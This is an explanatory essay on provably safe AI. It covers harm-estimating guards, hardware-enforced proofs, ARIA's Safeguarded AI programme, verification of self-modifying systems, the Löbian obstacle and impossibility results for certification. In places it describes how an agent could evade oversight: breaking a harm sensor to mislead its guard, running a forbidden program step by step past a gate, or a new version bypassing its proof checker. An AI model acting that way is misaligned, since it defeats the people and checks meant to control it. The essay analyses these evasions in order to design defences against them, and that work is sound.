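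Over 10,000 games, the shortlist guard with a small *α* blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With *α* close to 1, the guard blocked few actions, and the agent often exploded. At values in between, the shortlist guard did about as well as a guard that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With strict limits, the weighted-average guard also prevented every explosion. So the experiment shows no clear practical advantage for the cautious rules, although the theorem covers only those rules.

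Even a guard that knew the true model often let the agent explode when the guard allowed a 10 per cent risk per action, because the risks added up over 25 turns. The same can happen with a shield that keeps no record of earlier risks.

The data can also mislead a guard if the agent interferes with how people record harm. Suppose a factory's agent learns about pollution from a sensor. One theory predicts when pollution happens, and another predicts when the sensor reports it. While the sensor works, both theories make the same predictions, so data can't distinguish them. If the agent then breaks the sensor, the data favour the second theory, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping *α* small enough that both theories stay on the shortlist, and counting tampering itself as harm. The guard could then block the first attempt to break the sensor.

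For realistic problems, nobody can list all the models or compute their weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the weights and to find plausible but pessimistic theories. They call the resulting errors an open problem, because an agent might learn which actions are more harmful than the guard estimates.

Bengio has since developed the idea of a guard with no goals, called Scientist AI. It would only explain observations and predict the consequences of an agent's action, and a simple program would block the action if the predicted risk was too high. A predictor without goals has no reason to help the agent deceive people. But its predictions can still be wrong, and nobody has proved that training would produce a predictor without goals.

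### Proofs enforced by hardware

A guard protects people only from the systems it controls, and anyone with suitable chips can run an AI model without one. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose building the checks into hardware. A graphics processor would run a program only if the program came with a valid proof that it met agreed rules. Other machines would have "provable contracts", secure chips that check a formal condition before allowing an action. Further contracts would control how people change the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

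They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. In their scheme, each step would require a proof. Without one, the design software would not produce the virus, the processors would not run the uncertified software, the DNA synthesiser would not make the sequence, and the drones would not take off. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories would get this protection first, followed by the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

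An attacker might open the machine and replace the chip. *Provably safe systems* suggests sensors that detect tampering and then erase the cryptographic keys the machine needs, or destroy dangerous materials stored inside it. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could trigger this defence to disable the machine.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and claim that proofs are the only path to controllable AI. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Real computers have finitely many states. So if a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

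For a finite machine with limited inputs, every safety property that holds has a proof, because one could check every case. But the proof may be too long for anyone to produce, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that the machine is unsafe. A machine may also have a flaw that no one can find in practice. For example, an intruder could get into almost any computer by guessing a 256-bit key, but each guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right. People rely on these odds every day without a proof that intrusion is impossible.

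A proof also has to start from a correct description of the chips, sensors and surroundings. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI system can do what is provably impossible, but such a proof applies to the real world only as far as its description is accurate. The 2024 paper they later co-wrote with Dalrymple and colleagues is more cautious. It recommends combining proofs with methods that take less work, such as tests, because nobody knows when AI systems will reach each level of danger.

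### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of what their approach might do, and the world models these would need vary enormously. For translating a program from C to Rust, the model would only have to describe the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. An AI medical adviser would need a model of the human body. A system for stabilising the climate would need a model of how the climate responds to every intervention it might propose.

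Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that we lack adequate models of people and biology. Engineers can describe a processor completely because people designed it to follow a short list of rules. Nobody has a comparable list for a cell, an immune system or a person who reads a chatbot's advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe, as a realistic early goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the synthesiser's software only has to compare strings of letters, and engineers could prove that it does so correctly. But someone could change a few letters and get a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. The paper's more ambitious example is a system that rejects any sequence people could use to make something harmful. Proving that would require a theory that predicts what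 an unfamiliar sequence does in the body, which is far beyond current biology.

Dickson also objects that people can't measure the initial conditions. Even with a perfect set of laws, predicting the future requires an accurate description of the present. In a chaotic system, small errors in that description grow quickly. If an error of one part in a million doubles at every step, it becomes as large as the quantity itself after 20 steps. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only ten steps.

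A proof does not need exact predictions if it covers every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, because they doubt that anyone can model it both accurately and understandably. The world model would list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would have to prove that the system is safe in every case.

This works if people can accept the resulting restrictions. Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the model assumes that a pedestrian may run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A pedestrian on the pavement 1.5 metres from the car's path could be in its path within half a second. To be sure of stopping first, the car can't drive past at more than 2.5 metres per second, or 9 kilometres per hour, even if it reacts instantly. The guarantee would be sound, but few people would want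 a car that has to pass pedestrians so slowly. A model that assumes pedestrians rarely jump into the road allows normal speeds, but the guarantee then depends on whether they actually behave that way.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is true of known uncertainty, such as the range of winds in the drone example, but not of effects that nobody thought to include.

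They also argue that AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a person can win an argument or start an epidemic without predicting every step, by trying things and responding to what happens. A proof of safety also has to cover every plan, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. Even if an AI system has an accurate model of the world, people may not be able to read it.

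Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them. This is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong, because a guarantee based on doubtful assumptions is itself doubtful.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, doubts provably safe AI for another reason. He points out that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories seem completely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. Goertzel also objects that such a system might need an impossible amount of computing, and their reply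 to this is weaker. They acknowledge that building and verifying models based on physics would take immense computing power, and hope to reduce it by combining simpler models, as engineers do when they treat water as a fluid instead of separate molecules.

### Defining harm

We would still have to specify which outcomes are unacceptable even if we had a perfect world model. Engineers can use physical conditions for a car or a robot arm, such as never touching a person at more than a certain speed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. Nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but "don't hit a pedestrian" is clear enough to formalise as a condition on positions and speeds.

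Dickson objects that harm in general has no formal definition, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague. They consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice to leave a job is harmful depends on facts about a person's life that the chatbot may not know, and people may disagree even when they know all the facts. We could instead forbid the chatbot from giving advice it believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

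A specification might use a simpler measure in place of harm, such as the number of people who go to hospital. But a system that has to keep this number low could do so by discouraging sick people from seeking treatment. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure may match our judgement in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. More capable systems therefore need more accurate specifications.

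Harm can be defined more precisely by comparing an action with doing nothing. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to inaction. With this specification, a guard would not count an illness the patient already had as harm caused by a medical system. But suppose a patient will die without treatment, and the system recommends a useless drug instead of one that works. The patient is no worse off than with no treatment, so the system meets the specification.

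Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to AI safety also usually need a formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI could help people write better statements by suggesting cases where two drafts differ. They also recommend starting with tasks that need no general definition of harm, such as making computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, or AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. For such tasks, the dispute is mostly about how much work the proofs take, because engineers already prove similar properties. But their reply accepts much of what the critics say, and it leaves open whether anyone can guarantee the safety of a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

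### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a British government programme with a budget of £59 million. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it in 2024 under David Dalrymple, known as davidad, the lead author of the 2024 paper. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim, which was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular use, such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials.

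The programme had separate parts for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In April 2025, nine teams across Britain received funding to work on quantitative safety guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA dropped much of this plan in November 2025, when it cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. He had also expected to choose probably none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this part to the mathematical tools.

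ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy and transport. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chatbot. This plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. Companies did make them openly available, and ARIA decided that defending software against attacks was more urgent. In May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

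The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on open-source tools that many AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. A further call for proposals, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can adjust their goals as AI improves.

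The earlier projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. In one, the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA reports that the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems. This work is useful groundwork, but it does not yet provide a certified limit on the harm an AI system could do in a real supply chain.

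The move to cybersecurity makes success more likely, because a world model for software mostly has to describe a processor and an attacker. But the programme will also provide less evidence about the harder question of whether proofs can cover people, markets and living things. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, she plans to make models easier to audit and check them for consistency, without trying to prove them correct.

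Experts in AI security consider proofs important, but not the most urgent need. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, while better permission systems for AI agents ranked third. The ranking concerned specific dangers, such as an agent copying data out of a system without permission, rather than AI safety in general. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

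Dalrymple remains a technical adviser to the programme, but he has lowered his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe to 5 per cent and now puts more hope in AI systems that recognise moral truths and work together. He explains why in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The programme ends in late 2027. One of the open questions Ammann lists is how far it can rely on AI to do the work. Proof checkers can catch an agent's false proofs, but people still have to find its mistakes in the world models and specifications.

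## Systems that write code or change themselves

The case for safety by design is weakest for an AI agent that writes programs and runs them. CSER replied to the 2021 containment argument that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. Today's coding agents, however, routinely write a script, run it, read the error message and write another. They also help build their successors. Willison quotes an Anthropic document on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that mentions "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development".

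### Code that an agent writes

CSER's reply still works if designers restrict which programs the agent can run, even if it can write any program. A gate can accept only programs from a class that a sound checker can handle, as TACIT does with its restricted form of Scala, or it can require a proof with each program.

An agent can still carry out a forbidden program one step at a time. If the gate rejects an endless loop, the agent can run the body of the loop once, read the result and run it again. Over enough steps, it can compute anything a program can compute. The gate therefore needs rules that still hold when the agent runs many accepted programs in a row. "Never open a file without its token" holds for a sequence of programs if each program obeys it. "Never send more than ten emails" holds only if the gate keeps a running total across programs.

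Restricting an agent to one class of programs also prevents it from using languages and libraries outside that class. TACIT's compiler rejected few programs in tests, but the agents wrote the programs from scratch for a purpose-built library. An agent that has to fix a bug in a large C program must write C and run it to test the repair. It could do this in a sandbox without a network connection, which would limit what the code can do during the test but not after someone installs it elsewhere.

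If proofs are required, programs can be written in any language that has proof rules, but many programs would lack a proof. GPT-5.5 wrote proofs for only about one in seven VeriContest problems, so most of its programs would be rejected if full proofs of correctness were required. It is often easier to prove only that a program obeys a safety policy, but Claude's proofs that programs would not crash still took weeks, which is too slow for a script needed the same day.

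### Whether safety survives the next change

An agent that can write code can also rewrite its own. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input and never answers with the command DELETE. An update changes the program so that it answers DELETE wherever it used to answer ARCHIVE, and adds one to any answer that is a number. For any Turing machine *T*, consider this program:

```
answer(n):
    run T for n steps
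    if T has halted, return ARCHIVE
    otherwise return 0
```

The program is safe now, because it always answers and never answers DELETE. After the update, it answers DELETE for some *n* if and only if *T* halts. No algorithm can determine, for every *T*, whether it halts, so no algorithm can determine, for every safe program, whether this update keeps it safe.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under three conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether such an update leaves its status, safe or unsafe, the same. First, the update's effect must depend only on what the old program does, not on how its text looks. Second, the update must make at least one safe program unsafe. Third, a program that never answers anything must be unsafe both before and after the update. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status after the update, which some programs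 have and others lack.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether the next one will be. This is true of the update above, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update removes every answer except the one for input 0. This update makes every safe program unsafe, so we can always predict the result.

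A guarantee can last even if the system never stops changing what it does, contrary to another of the paper's conclusions. Suppose we start with a program that answers 0 to every input and apply the ARCHIVE update repeatedly, so that the next versions answer 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every version does something new, yet a short proof by induction shows that none ever answers DELETE. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every program, but a designer needs only a proof about one program and one way of updating it.

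### Proving each version before it runs

If nobody can find a proof that covers all future versions, the designer can require a new proof for each version:

1. The system writes the code of a new version.
2. The same system, or another one, writes a proof that the new version meets the specification.
3. A proof checker that the system can't change tests the proof.
4. The new version replaces the old one only if the proof passes.

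The specification must forbid the new version from altering or bypassing the checker. Otherwise, version 2 could have a valid proof about its own behaviour and then install version 3 without a proof.

Checking takes time, so a system that switches to each new version immediately always runs unchecked code for a while. Gumbau Mezquita proposes halting the system after each change until the check is finished. The service doesn't have to stop, because the old version already has a proof and can keep running while users wait longer for the improvement. If the system finds a hundred improvements in the meantime, it can combine them into one version and submit that, since the proof is about the new code, not the steps that led to it.

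The system also loses safe improvements that have no proof, or whose proof can't be found in time. Gumbau Mezquita raises this objection but doesn't estimate how many improvements would be lost. The loss would probably be greatest for neural networks. Current verifiers often fail even on tiny transformers, so they could not approve new weights for a large language model.

Designers can avoid this problem by verifying only the shield that checks the network's actions. The shield's proof holds for any network behind it, so the network could retrain every night without a new proof. Only a change to the shield or its model would require one. The guarantee covers only what the shield can enforce.

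### Supervisors and proof checkers

Developers could instead use a second AI system to supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than the system would observe only part of its behaviour and could miss a change for the worse in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this would have to be as general as the system, so it would need a supervisor of its own.

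The first half of this argument assumes that a weak supervisor can only observe what the system does on a limited set of inputs, but a proof checker can verify claims about all inputs. Suppose a program returns *x* + *x* for any whole number *x*. Observing a million runs wouldn't rule out an odd answer on the next, but a checker can establish that every answer is even by reading the code and a one-line proof that *x* + *x* = 2*x*. Because the system supplies the proof, the checker doesn't have to find one and can be far simpler than the system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts elsewhere in the paper that the verifier stays fast when the system has to supply proofs.

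The second half assumes that supervisors modify themselves, so each may stop working properly after its next change. A proof checker can stay the same for years. People still have to trust it, and Lean's bug in July 2026 shows a checker can be wrong, but it doesn't have to become more complicated as the systems it checks become more capable.

This answer works only for formally stated questions. Gumbau Mezquita also applies the regress to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. Researchers designed these methods partly for questions without a formal specification, such as whether a plan would be good for the people it affects. A proof checker can't replace the judge on those questions, so the worry that a judge will miss something is more serious. The theorem doesn't show how often that would happen.

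### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the utility it should maximise. While working on its task, the machine uses these axioms to search for a proof that switching to a new program now will bring more expected utility than continuing as before. If it finds one, it switches.

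Continuing as before includes the option of finding an even better program later, so the proof also shows that waiting would not be better. The machine can rewrite any part of itself in this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

A proof of usefulness is usually harder to find than a proof of safety. To prove that a new program never deletes a file, we might only have to examine its code. To prove that it will earn more utility, we also have to predict how its actions will affect the world. The machine can't improve until it finds such a proof. The proof also depends on the axioms and the utility function, so a machine with a badly chosen utility function could prove that a harmful change is useful.

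Recent self-improving agents rely on tests instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, discusses coding agents that edit their own code, producing a tree of versions. Earlier systems usually built on the versions with the best benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues found that these scores don't match an agent's potential for further improvement.

High test scores can't guarantee safety, even if the tests get harder with each version. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence in which version *t* behaves correctly on inputs 0 to *t* and incorrectly on all larger ones. If developers test version *t* only on inputs 0 to *t*, every version gets a perfect score despite being faulty. An ordinary system is unlikely to follow this pattern by chance, but the scores can't rule it out.

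### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for systems that use proofs to approve their successors. Suppose version 1 uses a proof system *F* and adopts version 2 only if *F* proves that version 2 is safe. Version 2 will apply the same rule to version 3. To prove version 2 safe, version 1 has to show that version 2 will never adopt an unsafe successor. The successors that version 2 will consider aren't known in advance, so version 1 needs the general statement that, for every program, if *F* proves that the program is safe, then it is safe.

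*F* can't prove this statement because of Löb's theorem. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any statement *C*, *F* can prove "if *F* proves *C*, then *C* is true" only if *F* can prove *C* itself. Let *C* be "*X* is safe", where *X* is a program that immediately calls HarmHumans. If *F* proved the general statement, it would prove it for *X*, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove that *X* is safe. A sound proof system can't prove that, because *X* is unsafe, so version 1 can't get the proof it needs.

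Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose *F* proves "if *F* proves *C*, then *C* is true". If we add "*C* is false" to *F* as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that *F* doesn't prove *C*. So it can prove its own consistency, because a contradiction in the enlarged system would give a proof of *C* in *F*. By Gödel's theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, which means *F* proves *C*.

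This problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, can prevent a system from approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It is different from the problem that some safe programs cannot be proved safe.

One partial solution uses a series of proof systems. *F*₁ is *F*₀ with an added axiom that everything *F*₀ proves is true, *F*₂ adds the same axiom about *F*₁, and so on. An AI system that uses *F*₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses *F*₉₉. But each generation has a weaker proof system than the last, and the series runs out after 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a variant that leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified, so that an AI system can approve successors like itself.

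Another solution is for version 1 to prove only that version 2 will submit every new version to the same external checker. This is a fact about version 2's code, and proving it doesn't require *F* to prove that *F* is sound. People decide once, from outside, whether to trust *F*, but no version can then switch to a better proof system without asking them. A reader's comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on self-trust, similarly proposes a learning algorithm with a "fixed meta level" that is still general enough for the AI system to become very powerful. The comment suggests that proofs about such a system might be easier.

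A system could also give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this idea in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to study when an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to change itself.

The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for everything it might observe. Every policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If reward depends only on outward behaviour, both policies get the same reward, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

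A real agent can't work out all its future actions in advance, so Demski and colleagues also consider one that chooses each action when the time comes. Their proof for this agent assumes that a self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and can't cause further self-modifications. It also assumes that the agent estimates the value of its later choices as well as if it already knew them. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

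They call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe" and present their results as sketches. The results also don't show that the agent is safe, because an agent with harmful goals and no reason to change will keep them.

### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define the properties strictly:

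- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

For the simplest version of the proof, let *A* be a system that judges whether programs always halt, and that always gives an answer itself. Consider this program:

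```
puzzle():
    if A(puzzle) = "always halts", loop forever
    otherwise stop
```

If *A* answered "always halts", the program would loop forever and the answer would be false. A safe *A* therefore never gives this answer, so the program halts. People who trust *A* can use this argument to prove that the program halts. *A* can't give the same answer without making it false, so *A* isn't an AGI by this definition.

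The same trick works on people. If a program loops forever when Ann says it halts, and halts otherwise, Ann can't correctly say it halts, but her friend can. Similarly, a second AI system could solve *A*'s puzzle. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't aim to show that human reasoning is better than AI, and they note that *A* could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. If the definition of AGI allowed a few failures on programs like this one, the proof would no longer rule out a system with all three properties.

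Time limits don't remove the problem. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that a short proof shows won't finish within *T* steps, but a safe and trusted system can't determine this unless the system itself runs for almost *T* steps.

Panigrahy and Sharan also try a weaker definition of safety that allows errors. If the system outputs "halts" with probability *p*, the program's true probability of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*, and the same must be true of "does not halt". They prove that for any such system that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it. The proof uses a program that estimates how often the system gives a certain answer.

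When a proof checker answers "don't know", it refuses the program. The theorem therefore adds little to Rice's theorem, which already implies that a sound checker has to refuse some safe programs. Safety in this sense also concerns false claims rather than harm, so a system that gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would count as safe.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and fast at once, where fast means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the system's size. Part of the argument uses two known results. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no fast method can always give the right answer unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out even a slow method that is always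 right. Agarwal notes that only the first result applies to today's language models, because their context and numerical precision are limited.

In the second part, Agarwal argues that an unsafe system could behave just like a safe one on every input a fast verifier has time to try. The main example is a system that takes a number *x* from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than a threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. A verifier that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same outputs from an aligned system with *θ* = 0.04 and an unaligned one with *θ* = 0.06.

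But a verifier that can read the system's parameters only has to compare *θ* with 0.05. Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the system itself, not just its outputs, so the second argument covers only verifiers that ignore the system's internals. When a company offers a model only over the internet, outside testers can see just its outputs, but the developer also has the weights.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network that has two inputs and 32 ReLU units and should output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval propagation proved this for up to 49 per cent of that region but failed for 64 per cent and above. The failure probably came from the loose bounds that intervals give, though Agarwal presents the result as confirmation of the limit. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The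 network is linear on each piece, so a verifier could quickly get an exact answer by checking them all.

The NP-hardness result still rules out a fast, perfect verifier for all networks if P doesn't equal NP. Agarwal accepts that developers can have any two of the three properties, and recommends that they state, for every safety claim, which property they give up, which inputs the claim covers and what it leaves out. A developer who can choose the network may not need completeness, because if the verifier rejects one safe network, the developer can train another that is easier to verify.
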